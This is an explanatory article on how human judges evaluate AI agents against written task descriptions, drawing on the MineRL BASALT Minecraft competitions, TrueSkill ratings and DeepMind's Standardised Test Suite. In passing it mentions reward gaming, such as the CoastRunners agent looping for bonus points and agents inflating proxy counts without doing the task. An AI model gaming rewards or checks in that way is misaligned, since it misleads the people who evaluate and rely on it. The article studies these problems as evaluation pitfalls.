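# Evaluating AI agents with human judges who read the task description

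## What it means to judge an agent against a written task

In human evaluation of AI agents, people read a written description of a task, look at what a system did, and decide whether, or how well, it did the task. Researchers use this method for tasks that a person can recognise as done but that a program can't easily score. Most disputes about the method are about ordinary details, such as whether the judge saw a whole video or a single picture, and one small task from a video game can illustrate most of them.

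### Agents, runs and task descriptions

An agent is a program that acts in an environment over many steps. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, until the attempt ends. The environment here is Minecraft, a game in which players walk around a landscape made of blocks, dig, build and carry things. The agent receives the image a human player would see on the screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements, twenty times a second.

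A run is one attempt at a task. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of Minecraft play and human judgments of it, records each run as an alternating sequence of states and actions. A state is one frame of video, and an action is the keyboard and mouse input at that moment. A five-minute run has 6,000 such steps.

The task description is the written statement of what the agent must do. This section uses an example from the MineRL BASALT competitions, in which research teams built agents for four tasks described this way. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reprints the 2022 description. The agent starts in the mountains with a water bucket, some cobblestone and two stone tools, and has five minutes to "build a beautiful waterfall and then reposition yourself to 'take a scenic picture'" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so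 whatever is in view when the agent ends the run counts as the picture.

Agents usually learn from a reward function, a program that turns what the agent did into a number. According to the official documentation of MineRL, the software that connects agents to Minecraft, these tasks have no reward function and rely on human judgement instead. For other Minecraft tasks, such a program is easy to write. The organisers also offered a task of making a diamond shovel, for which a program can give points each time the agent obtains the next item needed to make it. A reward function for the waterfall task is harder to write. A program could look for new water, and perhaps for water that falls some minimum distance, but somebody would still have to specify in advance what makes a waterfall beautiful and an angle good, on every mountainside the game can generate. A rough reward function could also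 let an agent score points without doing the task. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) recounts a well-known case in which an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners looped forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

Shah and colleagues, who organised the first competition, gave entrants a baseline agent to improve on. It had learned by imitating recordings of people doing the task. On the waterfall task, it learned to go near waterfalls, presumably to take pictures of them, but it typically did not create any. They guess that this is because pouring water makes up a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings, so an imitator mostly learns to walk and look.

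### The same run under different evidence

A judge may catch or miss this failure depending on the evidence they see. The table shows the verdict a careful judge would reach from each kind of evidence alone, for the baseline's habit and three invented runs.

| What the agent did | Last frame | Whole video | Action log | World before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked up to a natural waterfall and stopped facing it | Pass | Fail | Fail: no water poured | Fail: no new water |
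| Poured water off a cliff, moved away and framed it well | Pass | Pass | Water poured; picture unknown | New waterfall; picture unknown |
| Poured water off a cliff and ended the run submerged in it | Fail | Fail, although the waterfall exists | Water poured; picture unknown | New waterfall; picture unknown |
| Poured water into a hollow, then stopped facing a natural waterfall | Pass | Fail, if the judge notices | Water poured; picture unknown | New water, but no new waterfall |

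A judge can assess the picture from the last frame alone, but that frame is almost useless for assessing the building. The action log is better evidence for the building than for the picture, but it is still limited. In their dataset, Milani and colleagues count right mouse clicks as a stand-in for blocks placed, but they note that the same button also opens chests and crafting tables, so a logged click may or may not be a use of the bucket. They also warn against making such counts a target for agents, because an agent could raise the count without doing anything useful.

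Comparing the world before and after the run would show whether new water is falling and reveal the puddle in the last row. To judge the picture, the record would also need to include where the agent stood and which way it faced. But Shah and colleagues remark that real applications usually have no perfect simulator. If an agent books travel or edits a shared document, there may be no complete record of the earlier state.

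The remaining option is the video, which contains the most information but requires the most attention from the judge. The fourth run passes if the judge's attention lapses at the wrong moment. A check that required only a poured bucket and some waterfall in the final frame would pass it every time.

Studies differ on when a run ends, and so on which frame is "the last frame". Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, tested an agent named Mirror on the waterfall task. Mirror generates a short video of what should happen next and then works out the key presses that would bring it about. It never presses Escape, the key that ends a run, but its video component predicts a grey screen at the point where human players pressed it. Ryu and colleagues therefore treat a predicted grey screen as the end of the run, unless it appears before the agent has moved for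 a second. They also end the run at the time limit, so an agent that builds a waterfall and looks at it until time runs out can pass. Milani and colleagues, when they counted successes among the human recordings in *BEDD*, required the player to end the run by hand. Under this rule, several players failed because they finished the waterfall and then stared at it for three minutes until time ran out.

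### The choices in a protocol

Anyone who designs a human evaluation has to decide who the judges will be. Someone who has never played Minecraft may not know that a single bucket can make a large waterfall, or may mistake a natural waterfall for one the agent made. The organisers hired a small pool of contractors in 2021, and in 2022 they recruited online workers and screened them with a short quiz about the game.

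Evaluation designers separately decide what the judges see, including material beyond the run itself. In 2022, the judges saw the task description, two videos that began in the same place in the same generated world, and some examples of good performances with reasons why they were good. They did not see the action log. A protocol may also deliberately withhold information, such as which team built the agent.

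The judge then either compares the players or marks each one pass or fail. The 2022 form for the waterfall task did some of both. It first asked whether each player created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at it, which is the right question to ask given the baseline's habit. It then asked for comparisons (who chose the better location, who took the better picture) and an overall verdict of left, right or draw. A comparison can have a winner even when neither player did the task. One judge of a waterfall pair explained that the player on the left could not get up the mountain, while the one on the right had not finished either but at least seemed to know how to move around. That is a sensible answer to a comparison question, but it gives no reason to think that either agent can build a waterfall.

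Pass-or-fail rules also lose information. Ryu and colleagues wanted objective criteria, so they left out beauty and counted a run as a success if the agent placed the water and ended the run with the waterfall in view. Human players met this standard every time. Mirror met it in 36% of runs, and so did GoUp, the winning entry of 2022, which relied partly on hand-written scripts. The rule cannot show which of the two makes the better waterfall. GoUp's results also depend heavily on whether one asks about the waterfall alone or the whole task. Milani and colleagues found from the judges' forms that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to that of people but did much worse on location and on the photograph. Ryu and colleagues, working from recordings of the same competition, saw GoUp place the water and then freeze once it was underwater.

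Protocols also differ on whether judges assess only the outcome or the process as well. On the waterfall form, judges chose which player moved more efficiently and which seemed more human-like, though neither answer shows whether there is a waterfall. In other tasks, success can depend on the process. A companion task, finding a cave, forbids digging down from the surface, so a judge would have to watch the route to know whether an agent that ends the run inside a cave succeeded.

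Judges also have to interpret the task's wording. "Beautiful" and "scenic" are obviously hard to pin down, though a judge can fall back on taste. Plainer words cause problems too. An agent that used its cobblestone to divert a natural stream over a ledge would arguably have built a waterfall, but it would fail under the rule of Ryu and colleagues because it never emptied a bucket. The instruction to take a picture is harder still to apply. On AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* page, where entrants to the first competition read the task, the agent takes its picture by throwing a snowball while facing the waterfall. By 2022 the instructions for builders had changed to pressing Escape, and the listed starting items included no snowball, but the judges' form still had the snowball sentence. A judge who read it literally would have had to conclude that no agent ever took a picture. Presumably few judges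 did, since the more specific question about where the video ended offered an unplanned way round. Organisers can settle such points beforehand with clarifications and worked examples. If they leave each judge to settle them alone, part of the disagreement between judges is disagreement about the task.

Finally, someone has to combine the verdicts. The competitions turned comparisons into a rating for each agent, much as chess federations do with games. Ryu and colleagues report a percentage of successes over eleven test worlds. Their 36% fits four successes out of eleven, and the 45% they report for a version of Mirror that learned from recorded human actions fits five, so the difference could come from one run.

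### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent the verdicts are when the same judges, or different ones, evaluate the same runs again. Validity is how accurately the verdicts reflect whether the agent did the task. People often infer validity from reliability, assuming that judges who all agree must be right.

If five judges see only the last frame of a run in which the baseline walked up to a natural waterfall, all five will pass the run because the frame shows a fine waterfall at a good angle. They would pass it again next week. The judges agree completely, but every verdict is a false pass, meaning a verdict of success on a run that did not do the task.

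Adding judges would not help, because all five judges of the waterfall picture make the same mistake for the same reason. They don't see the part of the video in which the agent pours no water, and additional judges wouldn't see it either. Showing the whole video would fix the problem even with a single judge. The usual argument for a panel assumes that judges make mistakes independently, as they might through haste or a slip of the mouse. If each of five such judges is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

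Replacing the judges with a mechanical rule does not help either, because such a rule is perfectly reliable but can still be wrong. *BEDD* counts the recordings that were ended manually, and by that count 98% of the human waterfall recordings succeeded. For the cave task, the same count includes a recording that ends in under two seconds with a press of Escape, which Milani and colleagues attribute to a probable misclick.

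Shah and colleagues, who organised the first competition, expected verdicts to vary and planned to address this unreliability by calibrating the judges and collecting enough comparisons. They also expected that judges might overlook things that matter or give weight to things that do not, which is a problem of validity. They did not consider it a major problem for a competition, because entrants should be aiming at what the judges would say, but they add that in real applications it would be important for verdicts to correlate with real value. Their position seems coherent for awarding a prize, but it is of little use to somebody who wants to know whether the agent can build waterfalls.

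It is also unclear what a valid verdict would be for half of the task. Judges can be wrong about whether the agent poured the water, but there is no such fact about whether the picture is beautiful. The nearest thing to one is what people say when they look at it, so two judges may disagree and both be judging well. Low agreement on a fuzzy task could therefore mean that the judges were careless or that their tastes differ. The overall verdict also combines the question about the water with the one about beauty, unless the form asks them separately.

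### Four views

Designers of these evaluations have mostly taken one of four approaches. Some show judges two runs side by side and ask which did the task better, reasoning that people find this easier than scoring a single run. Others ask for a pass-or-fail verdict on each recorded run, because users need to know whether the agent did the job, and an agent can win a comparison when both agents failed. For professional work, such as a report or a design, some would ask an expert whether the product is good enough to accept. Others would stop using people for routine verdicts and rely on executable checks (programs that inspect the final state) where possible, and otherwise on model judges (AI models that read the description and the run).

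These camps disagree about how much agreement among judges is worth, how much a judge should know about the run and who made it, and how often a good-looking run gets credit for a task the agent did not do. For example, a judge who saw only the last frame of the baseline's run would give it credit for a natural waterfall. Much of the argument comes from a worry about what happens to this mistaken credit once developers train agents on the judges' verdicts.

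## The case for side-by-side comparison, as run in the MineRL BASALT competitions

The organisers of the BASALT competitions had to rank agents on tasks that no program could score. In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues call human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" here. They argue that any other measure would probably need a formal specification, which fuzzy tasks lack.

This argument supports using human judges, but not comparison in particular, because a person can also mark a single run pass or fail, or grade it from one to five, without a formal specification. The reason for preferring comparison comes from *BEDD*, where Milani and colleagues point out that it is hard to score an agent that has done only part of a task, and to keep such scores consistent across agents.

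The animal pen task shows why it is hard to judge runs one at a time. The agent has five minutes to fence a pen beside a village house, with a gate, and to get at least two animals of the same kind inside it. It must not pen any other kind of animal or harm the village. If an agent builds a sound pen with a gate but lures only one cow into it, a pass-or-fail judge has to fail the run, just as they would fail an agent that stood still. A judge who marks out of ten has to decide what a pen with one cow is worth, and every other judge has to settle on roughly the same value. A judge who sees the two runs side by side can say that the agent that built the pen got further.

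Some comparisons are harder. If one agent builds a pen but leaves it empty and the other gathers two cows without fencing them in, the judge still has to decide which half of the task matters more, and two sensible judges may disagree.

The organisers graded runs one at a time when they needed quick results. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* (2022) describe a provisional leaderboard for which the organisers would watch one recording per task and grade it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a random agent, 2 the baseline and 5 human level. These reference points partly address the consistency problem, but they leave only two grades between the baseline and human level. Under the rules, these grades did not count towards the final evaluation.

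### From task description to verdict

Both competitions used the same four tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a house in the style of a village. In 2022 agents had three minutes for the cave, five each for the waterfall and the pen, and twelve for the house.

The organisers recorded each agent playing in a fixed set of test worlds. Minecraft generates a world from a number called a seed, so agents given the same seed start in the same place with the same surroundings. *BEDD* lists eleven test seeds for each task, compared with the ten mentioned in the 2022 report.

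Each judge then reads the description and the worked examples, watches videos of two agents on the same seed, and fills in the form. The form ends with a verdict of left, right or draw.

The shared seed removes a large source of luck. One of the human players recorded in *BEDD* found a cave and ended the run in under three seconds. If a judge compared that run with one that began far from any cave, the verdict would mostly reflect where each run started.

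### How TrueSkill turns verdicts into ratings

The organisers used TrueSkill to convert the verdicts into a rating for each agent on each task. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel developed this system at Microsoft to match players in online games, and they describe it in *TrueSkill*. It assumes that each player has a skill that can't be observed directly, and it stores an estimate of that skill (the mean) and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty (the standard deviation).

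In each match, a player's performance varies around their skill by a fixed amount of noise, written β. The player with the higher performance wins, unless the two performances differ by less than a set amount, called the draw margin, in which case they draw. If both skills were known exactly, a player whose skill was one β higher would win about 76% of the time by Herbrich and colleagues' formula. *The Math Behind TrueSkill* (Moser, 2010) puts the figure at roughly 80%. In BASALT, the players are agents, and a match is one judge's verdict on two videos.

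On the default scale, a new player has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation σ of 25/3 (about 8.33), and β is 25/6 (about 4.17). Suppose a judge prefers new agent A to new agent B. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the draw margin and the small amount of uncertainty that TrueSkill normally adds between matches in case skills have drifted.

1. The variance of the difference between the two performances combines the noise and the uncertainty for both agents: c² = 2β² + σ² + σ² = 34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4, which comes to 173.6 before rounding. So c is about 13.18.
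2. The gap between the means, divided by c, gives t, which measures how far the result was expected. Here t = (25 − 25)/13.18 = 0.
3. The size of the correction depends on v, the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area to the left of t. At t = 0 this is 0.399/0.5 = 0.798.
4. The winner's mean rises by (σ²/c) × v = (69.4/13.18) × 0.798 = 4.2, to about 29.2. The loser's falls by the same amount, to about 20.8.
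5. The uncertainty shrinks for both. With w = v(v + t) = 0.637, the new variance is σ² × (1 − (σ²/c²) × w) = 69.4 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.637) = 51.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 7.19.

After this single verdict, A has a 76% chance of winning a rematch under the model. If A wins again, its mean rises by only 1.8 points, to about 31.0, because the result was expected. If B wins, its mean rises by 5.7 points, to about 26.5, and A's falls to about 23.5.

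Elo, the older system from chess, also predicts results from the gap between two ratings, but it keeps only one number per player and uses a fixed constant to control how far ratings move. TrueSkill changes a rating more when it is more uncertain, so a new agent's rating moves faster than a well-tested agent's. Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill for this uncertainty estimate and because it can handle comparisons of more than two agents at once. The second advantage made no difference in BASALT, because judges compared only two videos at a time.

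The evidence that TrueSkill predicts results better than Elo is mixed. Herbrich and colleagues tested both on games from the trial version of the shooting game Halo 2. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. The gap was much wider when each system was tested on the games that the other had predicted would be closest. TrueSkill was wrong in 31% of those games and Elo in 41%.

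The uncertainty estimate also helped the organisers decide which pair to show next. Herbrich and colleagues note that the most informative matches are those whose result is hardest to predict, so the organisers could save judging time by showing the pairs that would reduce uncertainty most. In 2022, AIcrowd planned a first round with up to fifty teams, then a longer second round for the best twenty that would run until their order settled. Choosing pairs by uncertainty makes raw win percentages of little use, because an agent that wins half its comparisons may be excellent or poor, depending on its opponents.

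### Combining the four tasks

To pick an overall winner, the organisers combined ratings from four tasks. They converted each rating x to (x − mean)/max(standard deviation, 1), using the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task, and then averaged the four results. Apart from the "max", this is the usual way to make ratings on different scales comparable, and it keeps a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the average.

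The floor of 1 is for tasks on which all the agents behave alike. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the standard deviation on such tasks is tiny, so dividing by it would turn trivial differences into large ones.

The 2021 house task was such a case. The agents' scores ran from −0.12 to 0.18, a range less than half the size of TrueSkill's typical uncertainty of around 0.7 about a single agent's rating. The standard deviation of the published house scores is about 0.09. Dividing by that would have given the top team, mina, a score of about 2 for what was probably noise.

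The floor affected who won in 2021. Recalculating the table without it puts the team obsidian first and KAIROS, the actual winner, fourth. KAIROS won because of the waterfall task, where it scored 2.81. Its other scores were close to zero (−0.23, 0.15 and −0.06). The organisers had wanted normalisation to prevent any one task from having too much influence on the result. The floor gives less weight to tasks on which judges could barely separate the agents, which seems right for the house task, but it leaves more weight on tasks with clear differences.

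### The 2021 competition

In 2021 a small group of hired contractors made the comparisons, and Shah and colleagues thank eight people by first name for this work. Reaching a reasonably stable ranking took thousands of comparisons, and the organisers announced the winners only about a week before the workshop where they were to present them. The organisers recommend that anyone repeating the exercise allow three months.

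The three best teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth averaged 0.05. Shah and colleagues say that a rerun might plausibly put the top three in a different order. A rough calculation supports this. If the uncertainty on each task is 0.7 and the four tasks are independent, their average has an uncertainty of about 0.35, several times the gap between first and third place. The gap between third and fourth is much larger, but still only about one standard deviation of the difference between two such averages.

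In the proposal, the organisers said they expected repeated evaluations by human judges to give similar and consistent results, but not identical numbers. The 2021 final probably met this standard for separating the top three from the rest, but not for the order of the prizes.

The final ranking was completely different from the one on the online leaderboard. During the competition, entrants were supposed to spend an hour or two comparing one another's agents for each new set of agents they submitted, and anyone else could contribute comparisons. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference in rankings to too few online comparisons. That probably explains most of it, but the judges were also different, and the published results do not separate the two causes.

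Judges in 2021 answered "draw" 80% of the time, according to the 2022 report by Milani and colleagues. (The 2021 retrospective gives no draw rate.) TrueSkill uses a draw as evidence that two agents are close in skill, but it treats a draw the same way whether both agents did the task well or neither made progress. At this draw rate, a large part of the judging budget is spent establishing that agents are hard to tell apart.

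### The 2022 competition

For 2022 the organisers moved the judging to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of 99%. They also had to get at least 65% of the tick boxes right in an eight-question quiz on general knowledge of Minecraft, such as what a bed is for.

Each judge had to justify the overall verdict in at least 100 characters. The organisers read these reasons and removed 417 answers, about 12%, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues found that the written reasons helped substantially with filtering, and they recommend the practice. Reading the reasons is a good way to catch judges who are not trying, but it is less likely to catch an attentive judge who missed the decisive moment in a video, because that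 judge's reason will still read well.

About ten of the workers gave more than 100 answers each, so they account for at least a third of the data, but no single worker gave more than about 10%. The evaluation cost $14,849 in total, or roughly $4.90 per valid answer and nearly $900 for each of the 17 agents in the pool. The 2021 proposal had estimated about $100 per submission.

The pool included two expert human players (both of them authors of *BEDD*), the organisers' baseline and an agent that took random actions. The table gives their normalised scores and those of the winning team, GoUp, as well as the share of draws on each task.

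| | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |
| Draws | 28% | 31% | 44% | 44% | 37% |

(The text of the 2022 report gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09. This matches neither the average of its four scores nor their sum, and is presumably a slip.)

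People ranked far ahead and the random agent came last, as one would hope. This is some evidence that the verdicts reflect real performance, but only for easy cases. Almost any method would separate a competent player from random key presses, so the result is little evidence that the verdicts are right for similar agents, and those comparisons decide prizes.

The draw rate fell sharply from 2021 to 2022. Milani and colleagues connect the fall with better agents, since the 2022 teams could start from a model that could already move around the game, but they acknowledge that the change of judges may also explain it. The 2022 pool also included two experts and a random agent, who would seldom draw with anyone else, whereas the 2021 results list only the teams and the baseline. So the draw rates alone don't show that comparison became more informative because the agents improved. The pen and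 house tasks still produced draws in 44% of answers, and the organisers collected extra answers on both to make the ratings more stable.

### The missing measure of agreement

None of the papers on these competitions, including their appendices, reports how often two judges gave the same answer about the same pair of videos, or any chance-corrected agreement statistic. This is a serious omission for a method whose reliability depends on human judgement.

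TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates do not show how much judges disagree, partly because the model has no term for the judge. If two judges disagree about the same two videos, TrueSkill treats the disagreement as variation in how the agents performed. The ratings can therefore look much the same whether the judges often disagree or the agents are close in skill.

TrueSkill's uncertainty also doesn't account for how few worlds the agents were tested in. Judges gave 3,049 answers, each comparing two videos, or about 90 appearances per agent on each task. If each agent had one recording per test world, each recording appeared eight or nine times on average. TrueSkill treats every appearance as a fresh performance, so the uncertainty keeps shrinking as judges give more verdicts on the same recordings. But an agent that happened to do well in those ten or eleven worlds will keep its advantage however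 many people watch. The uncertainty is better read as a measure of how settled the ranking of the recordings is, which may differ from how the agents would rank in new worlds.

*BEDD* identifies the videos behind each answer, so researchers could search the data for pairs that more than one judge saw. There may be few of these, because seventeen agents in eleven worlds make about 1,500 possible pairs per task, and judges gave between 682 and 914 answers per task. The organisers chose pairs to improve the ranking, but measuring agreement between judges would have required showing the same pairs repeatedly.

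### What the added questions revealed

The organisers recognised in their 2021 proposal that a team might get a low score without knowing why. They therefore asked judges about specific features of each run as well as for an overall verdict, although they accepted that features nobody had thought to ask about might influence the judges. In 2022 each form contained at least one direct question about what the players achieved and four to seven comparative ones. With the overall verdicts, the answers came to 27,905 separate judgments.

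On the waterfall task, these answers showed that GoUp did poorly on location and picture. Milani and colleagues note that a simple success mark for creating a waterfall would have hidden this. On the cave task, the answers showed that GoUp searched reasonably well and reached areas likely to have caves but still struggled to find one, so Milani and colleagues suspect a problem in the part of the system that recognises caves in the image. A developer can act on that, but couldn't tell from the overall score of 0.31 which part to fix. No machine-learning agent beat the human players on any of the questions.

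Milani and colleagues suggest that anyone using these forms check the judges' answers by looking at how the random agent scored on each question. It should do badly on all of them except the one about harming the village, since an agent that achieves almost nothing will rarely do damage. If judges had rated the random agent highly for the style of its house, they would probably have been clicking carelessly or confused by the question.

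This check takes very little effort and would expose a badly broken evaluation, but it would miss mistakes that judges make only on plausible runs. For example, a judge who mistakes a natural waterfall for an agent's work will still see that the random agent did nothing similar, so the evaluation will pass the check.

The written reasons were less informative than the answers to the questions. Milani and colleagues used an automatic tone analysis, which classified 63% of the reasons as positive in comparisons involving the random agent and 66% in those involving UniTeam, the runner-up. The difference was not statistically significant, although UniTeam's rating was far higher than the random agent's.

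### Five minutes per verdict

For each comparison, judges had to watch two videos, answer the specific questions and write a justification. The organisers expected this to take about fifteen minutes and paid $3.75, to give an hourly rate of $15. Judges took 5.12 minutes on average, which made the real rate about $44 an hour.

| Task | Time limit for each run | Mean judging time |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | 3 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
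| Waterfall | 5 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Pen | 5 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| House | 12 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

Two full-length cave videos take six minutes to watch one after the other, or somewhat over three if the judge plays them together, so the average time spent on cave comparisons is not alarming. Two full-length house videos take 24 minutes, or twelve if played together. A judge who spent the average time on such a pair cannot have watched both in full at normal speed.

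This doesn't mean the judges were careless. Runs can end well before the limit, and the human players whose recordings were used for training took about six and a half minutes on average to build a house. Judges could also speed up a video or skip through it, and judging times varied widely. For some questions, skipping does no harm. If one video ends with a tour of a finished house and the other ends in a field, the judge can choose between them without watching the preceding ten minutes.

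The short times are more worrying for questions about the process. The task description forbids breaking into an existing farm or attacking a villager, but an agent can do either in a few seconds in the middle of a long video. A judge who watches only the beginning and the end could easily miss this and still write a sensible reason for preferring the better house. The flat fee also rewarded judges for finishing quickly, so the written reasons and the threat of rejection had to counter that incentive.

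### Bias in a contest and in real use

Shah and colleagues saw little harm in biased judges for a contest, because entrants should be aiming for whatever the judges would favour. This defence assumes that entrants can find out what the judges reward. The 2021 proposal relied on the public leaderboard to show them, but the leaderboard's ranking was completely different from the final one. In 2022, the organisers were to give provisional grades after looking at one recording per task, while crowd workers would decide the final. Entrants therefore had a poor guide to the judges' tastes in both years. They could still work from the task description, but they could then lose a prize because of a bias among the judges that they could not have foreseen.

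Shah and colleagues did not extend this defence to real applications. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues move somewhat closer to such applications by offering the same verdicts as a standing benchmark and as data for training models of human preferences. Neither use can be defended on the grounds that the judges' opinion defines success, as it does in a competition.

### What a rating means outside its group

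A BASALT score describes an agent's standing among the agents in its pool. Shah and colleagues list this as a drawback of their method and warn that scores from different years are hard to compare. An agent's normalised score shifts whenever the pool changes, even if the agent stays the same, so the winning averages of 0.67 for KAIROS in 2021 and 0.73 for GoUp in 2022 do not show that GoUp was slightly better.

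Including people and a random agent in the pool partly solves this, because it gives readers fixed points at the top and bottom of the scale. Researchers can also use the published recordings to have judges compare a new agent with the same 17 players from 2022, and Milani and colleagues supply the software for doing so. The ratings should be comparable over time if later judges apply much the same standards as the original ones.

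Even with these fixed points, a rating does not show how often an agent succeeds. On the waterfall task, GoUp scored 1.21, the random agent −1.29 and the weaker of the two humans 1.94, which appears to put GoUp about three quarters of the way from random play to expert play. Yet it passed only 36% of its runs under Ryu and colleagues' pass-or-fail rule. The organisers needed only the ranking to award the prize, but someone deciding whether to rely on GoUp to make a waterfall would need to know its pass rate.

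## The case for pass-or-fail verdicts on recorded runs

A pass rate, unlike a rating, does not depend on which other agents were in the pool. A reader can understand GoUp's 36% on the waterfall task without knowing who else competed, and researchers can compare it with a rate from another year if the tasks and the pass mark have not changed. Researchers can also split pass rates by type of instruction to see where an agent fails. To do the same with TrueSkill, the organisers would have to compute a separate ranking for each type.

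Keeping the tasks and the pass mark the same is difficult. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has worked on this problem since 2020 in a series of studies of agents that follow typed instructions.

### Replayed episodes in a simulated room

The first agents acted in the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020). Two players share the Playroom, a setter and a solver. The setter receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looks around and types an instruction of their own. The solver carries out the instruction, or answers it if it is a question. People playing both roles produced 610,608 episodes with about 320,000 different setter utterances, far too many to write a check for each.

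The team evaluated each agent on episodes it had not trained on, replaying everything the human setter did and typed and putting the agent in the solver's place. Judges then skipped back and forth through each recording, marked it successful or unsuccessful, and noted when any success occurred. They annotated around 10,000 episodes per agent. The best agent succeeded in 57.0% of episodes, and an agent trained by imitation alone succeeded in 20.1%. Agents that could not see, or could not read the instruction, stayed below 5%, while people scored above 90%.

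Side-by-side comparison would have been awkward for interactions like these. In the BASALT competitions, two agents could attempt the same task from the same spot, but a person who makes up instructions as they go will not produce the same session twice. Much the same DeepMind team makes this point in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), adding that long interactions can diverge too much to compare, even when they start from the same state.

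A replayed setter cannot react, so the team left out two prompts, one of which asked the solver to hand something over. They also checked the replay results by having people play the setter live with four of the agents. Judges scored recordings of those sessions in the same way, and the best agent succeeded in 59.0% of them, two percentage points more than in the replays. Abramson and colleagues suggest this is because a live setter can step out of the agent's way. The other agents also ranked in the same order, with similar success rates. This is good evidence for replays, although the same kind of judge scored both sets of recordings, so the comparison would not reveal a shared bias.

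Two automatic measures worked less well. One was the agent's loss, which reflects how well it predicts a human player's next action. The agents that succeeded most often were worse at this than agents trained only to imitate. The other was a set of six scripted tasks, such as lifting a named object, which a program could score. These ranked the agents more sensibly, but human players did not get perfect scores, partly because the program's criteria for a finished task did not always match their own.

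### The Standardised Test Suite

The team still trusted evaluation by live interaction most, but each agent needed about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or some 180 hours of somebody's time. People also gave somewhat easier instructions to agents that seemed less competent, which made the test easier for weak agents.

The team's answer was the Standardised Test Suite, which Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) present in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. They picked 160 scenarios from a month of recorded play between people, with ten of varying difficulty for each of 16 kinds of instruction. For each scenario, the software replays the original episode up to a fixed point, such as when the setter finishes typing. During the replay, the agent only watches while its body repeats the human solver's actions. The agent then takes control for a fixed length of time while the setter stands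 still. Each agent plays each scenario ten times, which gives 1,600 recordings per agent. A judge watches each recording and places a single marker at the first success or failure, and the agent's score is the percentage of successes.

One instruction was to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle with a pillow. One agent instead picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion. Its movements looked purposeful and it handled two of the right kinds of object, but it failed the task.

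The suite took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation did. To find out how much accuracy the suite lost, the team ranked their agents by each measure and compared each ranking with the one from live interaction. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | How it tracked live human interaction |
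|---|---|
| Log probability of human actions (the loss) | Rank correlation 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | Rank correlation 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | Rank correlation 0.81 |
| Replayed episodes (2020) | 57.0% against 59.0% for the best agent; same order for all four |

The suite did best, but its lead is less certain than it looks. The published p-values for the first two correlations are consistent with a sample of about nineteen agents. At that sample size, the rough 95% intervals are 0.55 to 0.93 for the suite and 0.25 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks.

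A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the percentages match. An agent could score 40% on the suite and 70% with live users and still hold the same place in both rankings. The main advantage of pass-or-fail verdicts is that the rate is meaningful on its own, but the evidence for the suite concerns only the order of the agents. The team also chose the scenarios partly for their difficulty, so a different choice would have changed every agent's score. A score on the suite is best read as a success rate on those 160 scenarios.

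Splitting the results by kind of instruction revealed a difference that an overall rate would have obscured. An agent with no vision did reasonably well on questions, presumably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely when it had to act. The judges were not wrong to pass a correct guess, but a pass on these questions was weak evidence that the agent could see.

### How good people are at the test

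Human players averaged about 73% on the suite. Abramson and colleagues report that experts can get close to 100%, but they don't give the data. The team reviewed 100 failed attempts by ordinary players to see why they failed.

| Source of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player could not control the avatar | 2 |
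| Judge was strict about what counts as done | 15 |
| Answer or scene was ambiguous | 15 |
| Judge marked a success as a failure | 11 |

Of the 100 failures reviewed, 41 had more to do with the judging than with how people played. If that share held for all the human failures and every doubtful case were counted as a pass, the average would rise from 73% to about 84%. The true figure could be lower, since the team reviewed only failures and would have missed any false passes.

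Some judges failed a solver for typing an unnecessary message in the chat, and others rejected a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides. The instruction left open whether these details mattered, so careful judges could reasonably disagree about them.

On reference episodes with known answers, judges reached nearly 90% balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on true successes and on true failures. The team concludes that rating errors add little variance, but these errors can still distort the scores. If judges are right 90% of the time in both directions, an agent that actually succeeds in 40% of its runs will score 42%, and one that succeeds in 80% will score 74%. The gap between the two agents shrinks from 40 points to 32, and collecting more runs will not correct this.

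### Agents with and without human feedback

The 2022 follow-up study used the suite to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback improved an agent. In this kind of training, people judge an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent learns to behave in ways the model scores highly. For this study, people watched recordings and marked moments when the agent moved closer to or further from its goal.

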